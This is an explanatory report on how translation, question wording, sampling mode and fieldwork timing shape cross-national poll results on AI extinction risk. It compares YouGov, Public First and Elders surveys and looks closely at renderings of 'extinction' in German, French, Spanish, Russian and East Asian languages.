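# Translation and question wording in cross-national polls on AI extinction risk

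## Why the same question can measure different things in different countries

Cross-national polls on AI extinction risk ask people in several countries whether AI could wipe out humanity, and journalists and researchers usually treat differences in the answers as differences between nations. In August 2025, the polling company YouGov asked adults in nine Western countries to pick the most likely causes of human extinction from a list, and about one in eight picked AI, according to a later research paper for the company by English, Posthofen and colleagues. In September 2026, the research firm Public First asked people in six of those countries a different question, and between 55% and 65% rated the risk of AI destroying humanity as at least moderate, according to the Vesti.az article *Большинство жителей шести стран увидели в ИИ угрозу человечеству*.

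Opinion did shift in some places during the thirteen months between the two polls. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in the same month as the Public First results. In the United States, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while conservatives stayed at about 45%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. But the low 2025 figure also followed a much higher one. In April 2023, when YouGov had Americans rate AI separately from other dangers, 44% thought it at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. In 2025, the highest share in any of the nine countries was 16%, according to YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*. Americans are unlikely to have been alarmed in 2023, calm in 2025 and alarmed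 again in 2026, so most of the difference comes from the questions.

Within each poll, the highest and lowest countries are only seven to ten points apart. If changing the question can shift one country's figure by forty points, a seven-point gap between two countries needs checking before anyone attributes it to national opinion.

### From questionnaire to percentage

A multi-country poll begins with a source questionnaire, usually in English, which translators turn into the other language versions. Each item in it is a question together with its answer options, which matter as much as the question. In the American part of its poll *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), YouGov asked 1,128 adult citizens which dangers on a list, if any, were "the most likely to cause human extinction", and let them choose up to three. The list included nuclear war, climate change, a pandemic, an asteroid and the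 bees dying out. English and colleagues note that AI was labelled "robots / artificial intelligence". Someone who thinks of AI as a chatbot may well pass over an option that begins with "robots", so the label is part of what the item measures.

Translators choose a word or phrase in their language for each term in a poll question. For a question like Public First's, they must translate "destroy", "humanity" and each step on the answer scale. Two competent translators can choose differently, and each choice changes the question a little.

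Pollsters do not always interview people the same way in every country. For Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), interviewers telephoned people in Canada, Japan, South Korea and ten European countries, but met them face to face in Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia and elsewhere. Ipsos (2024) surveyed about 1,000 adults per country online for Google. It drew them from its own panels of volunteers, from partners' panels and through river sampling, which recruits people while they are browsing other websites. People answering online can reread the answer options, which people on the telephone have to remember.

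The date of the fieldwork also affects the answers. In January 2022, 43% of Britons named nuclear war among the most likely causes of extinction. After Russia invaded Ukraine, YouGov repeated the question and got 61%, while the shares naming other causes barely changed. If a pollster had interviewed one country before the invasion and a neighbouring one after it, the results could have shown an 18-point difference between the countries caused only by interviewing them a few weeks apart.

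Pollsters also weight their samples, counting people from under-represented groups for more than one person and people from over-represented groups for less, until the sample matches the population on chosen traits. In its April 2023 poll, YouGov weighted its American respondents by gender, age, race, education, past vote, party identification and voter registration. Few other countries have population figures for all of these traits (the French census does not record race). Weighting also cannot correct for a trait that the pollster leaves out. In the same American poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, against 37% of people who never used them. If an online sample had ten points too many frequent users and ten points too few people who never use the tools, it would overstate concern by about two and a half points, and weighting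 by age or education would not fully remove the error.

The published figure also depends on which answers are added together. Public First's majority is the sum of three answers: nearly inevitable, substantial and moderate. According to Vesti.az, an average of 25.8% of respondents chose "moderate", so without that answer the average would have been below 40%.

### Experiments and equivalence

Researchers test the effect of wording with a split-sample experiment, in which they randomly assign respondents to different versions of a question and compare the groups' answers. Because the assignment is random, the groups hold the same opinions on average, so a large difference in their answers must come from the wording.

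An American example shows why random assignment is needed. In early April 2023 YouGov found 69% support for a six-month pause on some AI development, using a question that cited the fears of the technology leaders who had called for one. YouGov suspected that the question was one-sided, so in a second poll it randomly gave respondents a bare question (57% support), the original question (61%) or a version that added the critics' reply (60%). If the second poll had asked only the bare question, the one-sided wording would have seemed to raise support by twelve points. But support under the original wording also fell between the polls, from 69% to 61%. The polls differed in date, question order and, slightly, the population they covered. Within the experiment, the results for the three wordings were at most four points apart, a gap that chance can easily produce with about 330 people per version.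 The experiment therefore rules out a very large effect of wording, but not a modest one.

Pollsters can't randomly assign nationality as they can question wording, so comparing countries depends on a further condition, called measurement equivalence. It holds when people with the same opinion give the same answers whatever their country or language. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of an online workshop text on the subject, says researchers too rarely check this condition and urges them to rule out measurement causes before explaining a national difference in any other way. A later chapter, *Measurement Invariance*, divides the condition into three levels, each stricter than the one before.

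A set of questions has the same structure across countries if the questions belong together in each one. For example, a doctor might gauge tiredness by asking about yawning, naps and cups of coffee. In a country where people drink coffee mainly for company, the coffee question doesn't belong in the set.

A poll question has the same units in two countries if an equal change in opinion moves the answers by an equal amount in both. A rise of ten degrees on a Celsius thermometer is much more warming than a rise of ten degrees on a Fahrenheit one, though both thermometers measure temperature well.

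The same starting point means that answers in each country also begin at the same level. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos when empty will track changes in weight correctly but overstate everyone's weight by two kilos.

Statisticians call these levels configural, metric and scalar. If only the structure matches, researchers cannot compare numbers. If the units are also equal, they can compare relationships, such as whether worry rises with age more steeply in Spain than in France. They also need an equal starting point to be confident that a difference between group averages does not come from the measuring scale, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Student Notebook* explains for comparisons between age groups. A ranking compares countries' averages or percentages, so it needs all three levels. Loupia (2026), in *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction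 de l’humanité*, took the equal starting point for granted when comparing 62.3% in France with clearly lower figures in Germany and Spain.

The usual statistical test of whether questions are equivalent across countries requires at least three questions on the same concept, according to *Take-Home Message*, the workshop text's closing chapter. The YouGov and Public First figures rest on one question each, so the test can't be applied to them. The questions may still be equivalent, but we can't tell from the published percentages.

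### The parts of a national difference

A simple piece of bookkeeping helps to keep the possible causes apart. For any two countries in the same poll:

observed gap = real gap in opinion + translation + wording and format + use of the scale + who was sampled and how + sampling error

The real gap is the difference that would remain if everyone understood the question and used the answer options in the same way. Translation covers shifts in meaning that appear in one language but not the other, such as a word for extinction that sounds milder or more final. Wording and format belong to the source questionnaire, and they contribute to the measured difference when a phrase or a type of answer option affects one public more than the other. Use of the scale covers habits that people bring to any survey, like agreeing with statements or avoiding the extreme answers. Sampling covers the choice of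 panel, whether interviews are done by phone or in person, the dates and the weighting.

Sampling error is the part of a gap between countries that is due to chance, and the only part with a standard formula. With 1,000 randomly selected people in each of two countries and true shares near one half, the observed gap will usually fall within 1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 / 1000), or about 4.4 percentage points, of the gap in the full populations. Online volunteers are not randomly selected, and weighting usually adds some noise, so 4.4 points is better treated as a minimum.

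Every term on the right is a difference between the two countries, so an error that both share equally drops out. This is the best defence of cross-national polls. English and colleagues rely on it when they warn that people misreport how much they use AI, and advise readers to look at differences between countries more than at the exact percentages. The advice is sound only if Spaniards and Germans misreport to the same degree, because otherwise the error distorts the difference between the countries too.

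Errors can also hide a real difference between countries by offsetting it. In a hypothetical example, 50% of people in country A and 38% in country B truly see a serious risk.

| Percentage points | Country A | Country B | Gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real opinion | 50 | 38 | +12 |
| Translation | 0 | +6 | −6 |
| Wording and format | +5 | +5 | 0 |
| Use of the scale | −2 | +4 | −6 |
| Who was sampled and how | 0 | +1 | −1 |
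| Sampling error | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Published figure | 54 | 54 | 0 |

A newspaper would report that the two nations agree. The alarming question raises both figures by five points, so it doesn't affect the comparison, but a stronger word in B's translation and a greater tendency to say yes there hide a twelve-point difference. With other numbers, the same effects could just as easily create a gap between two publics that hold the same views. A finding of "no difference" therefore needs the same checking as a large difference, though it rarely gets it.

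A single poll provides the observed result and, at best, an estimate of the chance error. Estimating the other components requires experiments on wording, studies of how different publics use response scales, and comparisons between translations. The components can also interact. For example, a vague translation may matter little in a yes-or-no question but a good deal when respondents must choose between "moderate" and "substantial".

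### Thinking it likely, worrying about it, giving it priority

The real gap in opinion also needs careful interpretation, because people may think a catastrophe is likely, worry about it, or want it near the top of the political agenda. Headline writers use "concern" for all three, which is easy in English because "concerned" can mean frightened or merely interested. The German word *besorgt*, by contrast, means worried.

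American polls from 2026 produced very different figures for how many people think AI extinction is likely, worry about it, or treat AI as a priority. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), a survey of 3,008 registered voters, found that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, and 6% put AI among their top two issues. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published at the end of September, found that 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The two surveys differed in wording and month, so the gap between 27% and 73% does not solely reflect the difference between likelihood and worry. The comparison between likelihood and priority is cleaner because both figures come from the same people. In The Argument's sample, a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left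 AI out of their top two issues. They made up more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely.

People can think an outcome likely without worrying about it, or worry about it without thinking it likely. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 62% of Americans thought an act of God at least somewhat likely to end the human race, but only 42% were concerned about it, and some believers may expect such an end without dreading it. For AI the two figures were close, at 44% and 46%. Worry also depends on what the poll has just mentioned. When YouGov asked about the end of the human race before naming any cause, 43% were concerned, but 66% were then concerned about nuclear weapons causing it. Anyone who fears extinction by nuclear weapons fears extinction, so the second share should be no larger than the first. Naming a vivid cause evidently creates some of the worry that the question then measures.

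How much priority people give a risk depends partly on whether the question makes them choose between risks. In Britain in 2022, only 16% of adults counted the bees dying out among the most likely causes of extinction, yet 72% told YouGov that there should be preparations for it. People can support preparing for one risk without giving up another, whereas naming two top issues means leaving out all the rest. Polls that rank AI as a concern across countries can also combine different worries about it. *AI becomes a top global concern*, by Zhang and Johnson, describes a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, in which just over a third placed AI development among their main concerns for the next five years. A respondent thinking of jobs and one thinking of extinction would give the same answer.

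People can also differ on which event they are estimating. Specialists give estimates of "p(doom)", their guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe, but some mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out. If specialists do not share a definition, survey respondents in six countries probably do not either.

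The gap between two groups can be much larger on one of these quantities than on another. Among Americans in YouGov's 2023 poll, 30% of adults under 30 and 13% of those 65 and older thought humanity at least somewhat likely to end within a decade, a gap of 17 points. For concern about human extinction, the figures were 62% and 29%, a gap of 33 points. Countries may well differ in the same way. If so, a ranking of countries by worry could disagree with a ranking by expected likelihood even if both were accurate, and a poll that asked about worry in one language and, through a loose translation, about likelihood in another would be comparing two different things.

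## What the multi-country polls asked and found

At least three organisations have polled people in several countries about AI as a danger to humanity. In August 2024 the communications consultancy Portland surveyed people in five countries for The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela. The Elders' *Existential threats* summarises the results. YouGov polled nine Western countries a year later. In September 2026 Public First polled six of those nine for the news site Politico.

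| | The Elders | YouGov | Public First for Politico |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | August 2024 | August 2025 | September 2026 (13th to 15th in the United States) |
| Countries | Brazil, India, Indonesia, South Africa, United States | Australia, Britain, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, United States | Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain, United States |
| Sample | 10,659 in all, about 2,100 per country | 1,128 in the American part | Not given in press reports |
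| Mode | Not stated; local languages | Online panel | Online in the United States |
| Question | Whether AI is a significant threat (paraphrase) | Which dangers are "the most likely to cause human extinction" | How great the risk is of AI destroying humanity (paraphrase) |
| Options | Not stated | Up to three from a list, including "robots / artificial intelligence" | Nearly inevitable, substantial, moderate, very low, none (paraphrase) |
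| Result | 60% across the five countries | AI 9–16%, nuclear war 53–65% | At least moderate 55–65%, very low or none 22–33% |
| Named countries | No AI figures by country | The article gives only the range | United States 63%, France 62.3%, Germany and Spain clearly lower |

### Three different questions

Only the Elders poll reached beyond the West, and its AI question was not about extinction. The summary's title could lead readers to think that 60% of respondents expect AI to end humanity, but they called AI a "significant threat", which can mean a threat to almost anything. In the same survey, 81% worried about losing jobs to automation and 80% feared cyberattacks that use AI. Since 60% and 81% add up to 141%, at least 41% of respondents must have both called AI a significant threat and worried about job losses. That is more than two-thirds of the 60%, and many of them may have had their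 jobs in mind when they called AI a threat.

YouGov asked about extinction with a list item, in which respondents pick the most likely causes from a fixed list. The share choosing AI ranged from 9% to 16% across the nine countries, so people in the highest country were nearly twice as likely to choose it as people in the lowest. For nuclear war, the highest share was only about a fifth above the lowest. Nuclear war came first in every country, and its lowest share was 37 points above the highest share for AI. A translation error in one or two languages could not have produced this gap, because it appeared in every country, English-speaking or not.

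Public First used a single-risk item, which asked about AI alone, so respondents did not have to choose between AI and other dangers. Its American results are the easiest to reconstruct. Sputnik (2026), in *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在*, reports that 17% thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, 46% called the risk substantial or moderate, 15% called it small and 7% said there was no risk. The remaining 15% did not answer. *Anket*, a report by the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, puts "substantial" at 20%, which leaves 26% for "moderate".

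Anadolu reports that a third of respondents chose "moderate", which cannot be right if 63% chose that answer or a stronger one. It also reports that 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's rated the risk as moderate, which makes sense only if those shares include the stronger answers. A reader relying on press reports could easily compare one country's "moderate" with another's "at least moderate".

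The reports also translate the answer scale differently. Vesti.az gives the top answer in Russian as *почти неизбежный*, "almost inevitable", while the Chinese and Turkish reports both use "almost certain". For the second answer, the Russian word means "substantial", but the Turkish phrase, *ciddi derecede yüksek*, means "seriously high". Journalists wrote these versions, and nobody in Germany or Spain answered a question that used them. They still show how much reasonable translations of one scale can differ, since someone who would call a risk "substantial" might hesitate to call it "seriously high".

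English-language coverage also reworded the results. The Common Dreams headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) presents a rating of risk as fear, although about four in ten of those Americans had rated the risk only "moderate".

The choice of cut-off also affects how unusual a country looks. Vesti.az reports that an average of 12% across the six countries thought destruction nearly inevitable. Among Americans the figure was 17%. If Politico counted each country equally and used the same American poll, the other five averaged 11%. Americans therefore stand out on the strongest answer, but on the headline measure they are less than a point above the French.

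### How much of the spread could be chance

The margin of 4.4 points given earlier applies to two countries chosen in advance. Anyone who looks at six results and then compares the highest with the lowest has picked the two most extreme, and chance alone will usually put some distance between those. If all six publics held the same opinion and each sample had *n* people, the gap between top and bottom would exceed the following value only one time in twenty:

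4.03 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here *p* is the share of respondents giving the answer. With *p* at 0.6 and 1,000 people per country, the limit is 6.2 points. The actual gap was about ten points, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it, even after some allowance for weighting. For nine countries, the multiplier rises to 4.39. With *p* at 0.125, roughly the average share for AI in YouGov's list, the limit is 4.6 points, and the actual gap was seven. Both polls therefore found some differences between countries, but the calculation cannot separate differences in opinion from the effects of translation or sampling.

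Public First also asked whether AI development had gone far enough and should slow down. Between 45.1% and 50.8% of respondents in each country agreed, while between 30.6% and 39.8% preferred to build more powerful models. If each country's sample had 1,000 people, the 5.7-point spread in agreement could arise fairly often by chance, even if the six populations held identical views. With 2,000 people per country, chance would rarely produce a spread above about 4.5 points. Readers therefore need the sample sizes to tell whether the six countries differ on slowing down.

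### Polls of general unease

Multi-country polls on extinction are rare compared with polls on AI in general. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a database of 1,785 poll questions from 50 countries, has eight questions on extinction risk, in two groups. Neither group covers more than two countries. Writers who want an international comparison therefore often take one from a poll about something else.

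For the survey described earlier, Pew Research Center interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025 and asked whether they felt more concerned or more excited about AI. Google has commissioned a yearly study of attitudes to AI. Ipsos interviewed 21,043 adults in 21 countries for it in autumn 2024 (Ipsos, 2025) and about 21,000 a year later (Ipsos, 2026). Ipsos also runs a 32-country survey in which people agree or disagree with statements about AI. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, asked 6,961 people in six countries which parts of life AI puts most at risk and what the law should protect.

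Three more polls appeared in 2026. In Public First's survey of 15 countries, AI development ranked above immigration, energy security and rivalry between great powers among people's worries for the next five years (GZERO Media, 2026). *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) describes a nine-country survey by Mandate on whether AI already harms society. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 of 37 countries.

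| Poll | Countries | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2025 | 25 | Concern against excitement |
| Ipsos for Google, 2025 | 21 | General attitudes to AI |
| AlgoSoc, 2025 | 6 | Parts of life at risk, and regulation |
| Public First, 2026 | 15 | Main worries for the next five years |
| Mandate, 2026 | 9 | Whether AI already harms society |
| Gallup, 2026 | 37 | Positive and negative feelings |

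Gallup's positive result and Public First's alarming one came out in the same week, but they do not contradict each other. In Spain, for example, 37% of people told YouGov in August 2025 that their overall attitude to AI was positive and only 21% that it was negative, the most positive result among the nine countries. A year later, at least 55% of Spaniards saw a moderate or greater risk of AI destroying humanity. Some opinion changed in between, but a person can also like using a technology and think it might end badly. A score for unease about AI, whether low or high, is therefore weak evidence of how people feel about extinction. People who dislike AI because it threatens their jobs or fills their news feeds with junk may never have thought about extinction.

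These polls supply most of what is known about opinion in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Public First polled 15 countries, including Nigeria, South Africa, Brazil, Mexico, India, Indonesia and Vietnam. The Elders' summary also cites other organisations' polls, in which 79% of Chinese and 68% of French respondents thought AI development should pause, and 55% of Taiwanese aged 30 and under wanted a government moratorium. But people can want a pause for many reasons, and the French result concerned surveillance and disruption to work. *What does the public think about AI?*, a review from the Centre for the Governance of AI, draws mainly on North American and European surveys and warns against extending its findings to other regions.

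### Whether countries keep their places

If a country ranked high or low regardless of the question, its position would be hard to attribute to one phrase or translation. This can be tested only for a few Western countries, because few other countries have separate results in polls on extinction.

Americans were among the more negative respondents in all three polls. In Public First's poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of destruction, near the top of the range, and 22% thought the risk small or absent, matching the lowest figure among the six countries. In YouGov's 2025 poll, Americans and Britons were the most negative about AI overall, with 38% to 39% unfavourable and 25% favourable. In Mandate's survey, 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI already harms society, against 35% of people in continental Europe. Britain's position on the destruction question is known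 less precisely, because Loupia reports only that Germans and Spaniards were clearly less worried than the French. That leaves Britain, Canada and the United States near the French figure or above it.

Spaniards were among the least likely of the six publics to see a risk of destruction, and YouGov found that 49% of them expected AI's benefits to outweigh its drawbacks, compared with 25% to 28% in the English-speaking countries. Germans were also less likely to see a risk of destruction, and in 2025 they were unusually positive about some uses of AI. On transport, the share of Germans who saw a good effect exceeded the share who saw a bad one by 43 points, compared with at most 26 points in any other country.

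France compares differently with other countries depending on the question. On general attitudes, it was in YouGov's less negative group, the five Western European countries where between 14% and 27% expected AI's drawbacks to outweigh its benefits, compared with 31% to 36% in the English-speaking countries. On Public First's question about destruction, the French answered much as the Americans did. The French may combine an ordinary view of AI's everyday effects with an unusually dark view of its worst outcome. Their opinions may also have changed between August 2025 and September 2026, or the French version of Public First's question may have been a little stronger than the others. The published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right, so the French wording is the one most worth checking.

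Translation also complicates the wider pattern. In the countries that YouGov found more negative, most people read the questions in English, with Canada a partial exception because of its French speakers. Everyone in the more positive group read a translation. Milder wording in the translations could therefore make people on the continent seem less negative than they are, but it could hardly explain the largest gaps. On job security, Britons who saw a bad effect outnumbered those who saw a good one by 56 points, whereas in Italy and Spain those who saw a good effect led by six and ten points. A general softening in translation should also have affected answers when YouGov asked workers whether AI threatened their current job, yet on that question the English-speaking countries were spread across the ranking.

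People in continental Europe may also seem less worried about AI because more of them are undecided. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41% and 45% of Mandate's respondents gave neutral answers or said they did not know when asked about AI's merits. YouGov's results give this explanation less support, because between 33% and 40% of people were neither positive nor negative in each of its nine countries, including the English-speaking ones.

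Familiarity with AI does not explain the order of countries either. Within the United States, frequent users of AI tools worried more about extinction than people who never used them. But Spaniards were less alarmed than the French, even though they used AI more. YouGov found that 46% of Spanish men and 36% of Spanish women used AI at least weekly in their personal lives, compared with 32% and 21% in France.

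In the United States, Harris and Trump voters were ten points apart on the destruction question, the same gap as between the highest and lowest of the six countries. The political make-up of a sample still has little effect on the total. If the share of Harris voters in Public First's American sample had been ten points too high and the share of Trump voters ten points too low, the American figure would have risen by only one point.

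### Who answers, and how

An online poll misses people who are not online. The resulting error has a simple form:

error = share of people offline × (answer of people online − answer of people offline)

Suppose that in two countries 60% of people online and 40% of people offline see a serious risk, and that the offline figure is lower because many of those people have heard little about AI. If 95% of adults are online in the first country and only half are in the second, the true national figures are 59% and 50%. An online poll would show 60% in both countries and miss the nine-point difference.

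The error is probably modest in the countries that YouGov and Public First compared, where most adults use the internet. It could be much larger in India or Indonesia, where online panels reach city dwellers and the better educated more easily than people in the countryside. Results from such a panel describe the part of the population that is online, so ranking them against Danish or Canadian results compares part of one population with nearly all of another.

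Weighting corrects some of this. Public First weighted a different poll, of 2,007 British adults in August 2026, by region, social grade, and interlocking age and gender (Walkden, 2026, *New Polling for POLITICO*). Interlocking means that the firm set a separate target for each combination of age and gender, such as women aged 18 to 24. Social grade is a British classification based on occupation, so pollsters in Spain or Canada have to use another measure, and samples from different countries then match their populations in slightly different ways.

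Weighting by age cannot make the people who joined a panel resemble those who did not. In Spain, YouGov found that 70% of people aged 18 to 24 used AI at least weekly for personal purposes, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. The 23% figure describes only older Spaniards who answer online surveys.

Some pollsters leave out the oldest adults. AlgoSoc, whose survey included Japan and South Africa, polled only people aged 18 to 70. In YouGov's 2023 American poll, people aged 65 and over were far less concerned about human extinction than the young, so an age limit would probably raise measured concern in the United States. It would distort the results more in Japan, where a large share of adults are over 70, than in South Africa, where few are.

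Telephone and face-to-face interviews reach some people whom online panels miss, but differences between the two methods may affect the answers. In Pew's 2025 survey, the countries surveyed by telephone were mostly richer and those surveyed face to face were mostly poorer. Part of any difference between answers in Germany, where Pew used the telephone, and Indonesia, where it interviewed people in person, may come from the method. People may be more reluctant to admit in person that they know nothing about a subject, or more inclined to give the answer they think the interviewer wants. Comparing Germany with France, or Brazil with India, avoids this problem because Pew used the same method for both countries in each pair.

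Pew has changed its survey method in several countries, which provides some evidence of how much the method affects answers. According to Pew Research Center's *Spring 2026 Global Attitudes Survey* (2026), the differences between methods are negligible on some questions and more pronounced on others. A correction worked out for a question about democracy might therefore be wrong for one about AI. To learn how much the method affects answers about extinction, a pollster would have to ask comparable samples in one country the same extinction question by telephone, online and face to face.

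The polling dates matter too, especially for Public First. It polled Americans during a week of public argument about AI, after two Anthropic employees, according to Sputnik, had put the chance of AI destroying humanity within ten years at 10%. YouGov polled Britons about AI after the same run of warnings. The American results were reported on 16 September, and results for all six countries a week later. If Public First interviewed Germans and Spaniards after the argument had died down, or if their newspapers had given it less space, the gap between their lower figures and the American ones may partly reflect that week's news. Repeating the poll in a quieter month, with the same questions and dates in every country, would show whether the gap lasts.

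## Translating "extinction" and "existential"

Even in English, pollsters can describe the end of humanity in several ways. YouGov asked Britons how long it would take "for humans to die out" (*Survey Results*, 2022). In 2025 it used "human extinction" in a list item, and its article on the results also mentioned warnings that AI could "wipe out humanity". Several press reports on Public First's poll refer to AI destroying humanity.

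An English speaker may take "die out", "wiped out", "destroyed" and "extinct" to describe the same event, but the terms differ in whether they imply an outside cause and whether they allow for survivors. A species can die out simply because it has too few young, but it is wiped out only if something kills it off. A bombing raid can destroy a city in a night and leave most of its people alive, whereas an extinct species has no survivors. In the British poll, 3% expected humans to die out within 100 years and 24% expected it to take more than 1,000. Those answers are consistent with a slow process, but the question named no cause and YouGov did not test a second wording.

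Translators face the same choice, often between words that differ more in meaning than the English ones do. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies the translation of an AI extinction question, so any claim about which direction a particular word shifts the answers is still a hypothesis, even if dictionary definitions make it plausible.

### One sentence in four languages

Hundreds of AI researchers and company heads signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* in 2023. Its single sentence calls for mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI". Researchers also use the statement as a survey item. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people at a Harvard University event rated their agreement with it on a five-point scale.

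Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence in a speech in September 2023. The table compares the original with the Commission's German (European Commission, 2023) and French texts, and with the Spanish text, Von der Leyen's *Discurso sobre el estado de la Unión de 2023*.

| | English | German | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | extinction | *Aussterben des Menschen* (the dying-out of man) | *extinction* | *extinción* |
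| AI's part in it | from AI | AI "leads to" it | *par l'IA* (by AI) | *derivado de la IA* (arising from AI) |
| Rank among risks | alongside | *neben* (beside) | *au même titre que* (on the same footing as) | *a la par con* (on a par with) |
| The other risks | societal-scale | *gesellschaftlich* (societal) | threatening the whole of society | affecting the whole of society |

The Commission's translators were working on a speech and had no reason to make the versions match as survey items. Still, they started with the same sentence a pollster's translators would have, and they produced three rather different claims.

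Only the German version specifies who would go extinct. It uses *der Mensch*, a singular that refers to the whole species, just as *der Wolf* can mean wolves in general. The French version comes closest to saying that AI itself would cause the extinction, because French uses *par* ("by") to introduce whoever carries out an action.

The difference shown in the row on rank would probably matter most in a poll. A German could agree that AI belongs beside pandemics and nuclear war while thinking it by far the smallest of the three dangers. The French and Spanish versions put AI closer to equal priority with the other two, so people who take AI seriously but fear nuclear war more would probably be less likely to agree with them. The loss of "scale" in German probably matters less, because the examples of pandemics and nuclear war indicate the size of the risk.

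### German: dying out, wiping out and exterminating

Larousse's entry for *aussterben* marks the verb as intransitive and gives animal species and traditions as its subjects. Verbformen's *Sentences with German verb aussterben ⟨Interrogative⟩* defines it as ceasing to exist through a lack of descendants. AI can lead to *Aussterben*, as in the Commission's text, but the verb *aussterben* cannot take people as its object. Germans also use the verb when they argue about birth rates, so some respondents may think of low birth rates before they think of AI.

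*Auslöschung* comes from a verb for putting out a flame or wiping something out. ConceptNet, a database of relations between words, lists the German words for annihilation, extermination and destruction among its synonyms, and "holocaust" and "liquidation" among its related terms. A German reading the word in a questionnaire may therefore picture deliberate killing.

A third candidate, *Ausrottung*, is even harsher. Woerter.ru's *Описание существительного Ausrottung* defines it as the complete killing of a group or species, but also translates it as "extinction" in an example about overfishing. ConceptNet gives "extinction" as a synonym of *Auslöschung*. All three German nouns can therefore become "extinction" when translated back into English, and a pollster who checked a German questionnaire only through back-translation might never learn which noun respondents had read.

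Journalists have already made this choice differently. Graphic News' *Experten der Künstlichen Intelligenz warnen vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2023) used *Auslöschung* ("wiping out") to report the Center for AI Safety's statement to German readers. The page's Dutch web address uses *uitsterven van de mens*, with the Dutch counterpart of *aussterben* ("to die out"). If a pollster did the same, any difference between German and Dutch answers would partly reflect the difference between those two words.

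It is harder to say which word would produce the higher figure. Suppose a respondent gives a 2% chance to AI killing everyone, 6% to an AI catastrophe that some people survive, and 1% to humanity slowly dying out because AI has led people to stop having children. If she takes "destroy humanity" to cover the two catastrophes, her answer is 8%. If she takes "die out" to cover only the cases in which nobody is left, it is 3%. For anyone who reads the words in this way:

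answer to "destroy" − answer to "die out" = chance of a catastrophe with survivors − chance of a slow dying-out

A word for destruction would then raise the figure whenever people find a partial catastrophe more likely than a slow decline, as most probably do. But it could also lower the figure among people who see AI as a tool and can't imagine it attacking anyone. *Ausrottung* would probably have this effect on the most people, because it usually implies intent. Few respondents work through percentages like this, though, and on a five-point scale many would choose the same answer under either wording.

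### French and Spanish: close relatives with different emphases

French has an obvious counterpart to each English noun. *Extinction* applies to species, as in English, but also to putting out fires and lights. *Destruction* implies that something does the destroying, and it does not rule out survivors. *Disparition*, "disappearance", is the mildest of the three. An endangered species is *en voie de disparition*, but *disparition* can also mean that a person has gone missing, or serve as a euphemism for death.

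In a question about likelihood, *disparition* might raise the figure slightly, since humanity could disappear in many ways. In a question about worry, it might lower the figure, because the word doesn't bring an attack to mind. A pollster who used it in both questions could find that French respondents consider extinction more likely than people in other countries do, but worry about it less.

Loupia's article on the Public First poll uses *destruction de l'humanité* in its headline, while a summary on the same page uses *le risque d'extinction* for the same 62.3% figure. The difference matters little to a reader, but each respondent saw only one version of the question, and it is unclear from the article which word that version used.

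The Spanish nouns *extinción* and *destrucción* are close to their French equivalents in form and meaning. French respondents were clearly more likely than Spanish respondents to see at least a moderate risk, but if Public First's translators used the obvious word in each language, the choice of outcome word can explain little of that gap. It may explain more of the gap between France and Germany. German *Extinktion* is a specialist term, so a translator must choose an everyday word that suggests either dying out or killing more strongly than "extinction" does.

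### Russian: a population in decline or a target

Russian distinguishes dying out from destruction as sharply as German does. *Вымирание* (*vymiranie*) describes how mammoths died out, but Russians also use it for emptying villages and a shrinking population. *Уничтожение* (*unichtozhenie*) means destruction, and its root is the word for "nothing", so it sounds more complete than the French *destruction* and probably leaves less room for survivors. Woerter.ru also gives *истребление* (*istreblenie*), extermination, for *Ausrottung*.

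Vesti.az used *уничтожение человечества* (the destruction of humanity) in its report on the six-country poll, though its headline referred only to a threat to humanity. A question that used *вымирание* (dying out) might draw agreement from people who worry about falling birth rates but have no particular view of AI, while *уничтожение* would more strongly suggest to them that AI is an attacker. Switching words between two polls could therefore look like a change in Russian opinion, in either direction.

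Pollsters who extend their extinction questions to Russia, China, Japan or South Korea could still settle the renderings before they collect any answers.

### Chinese, Japanese and Korean: species, dynasties and doomsday

Chinese *灭绝* (*mièjué*) is the usual word for the extinction of a species. It also forms part of the term for genocide, *种族灭绝*, so unlike *aussterben* it covers both dying out and being killed off. *毁灭* (*huǐmiè*) means to destroy or ruin, and it can apply to a city, a planet or someone's hopes. Sputnik's Chinese report on the American results uses *毀滅人類*, "destroy humanity", in both the headline and the text.

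*灭绝* can mean either dying out or being wiped out, so the choice between it and *毁灭人类* ("destroy humanity") probably depends more on whether anyone survives than on whether something does the killing. *毁灭人类* can describe a ruined civilisation in which some people live on, so it might draw slightly higher estimates. But the phrase is also common in disaster films, and a respondent who finds it melodramatic may give a lower estimate.

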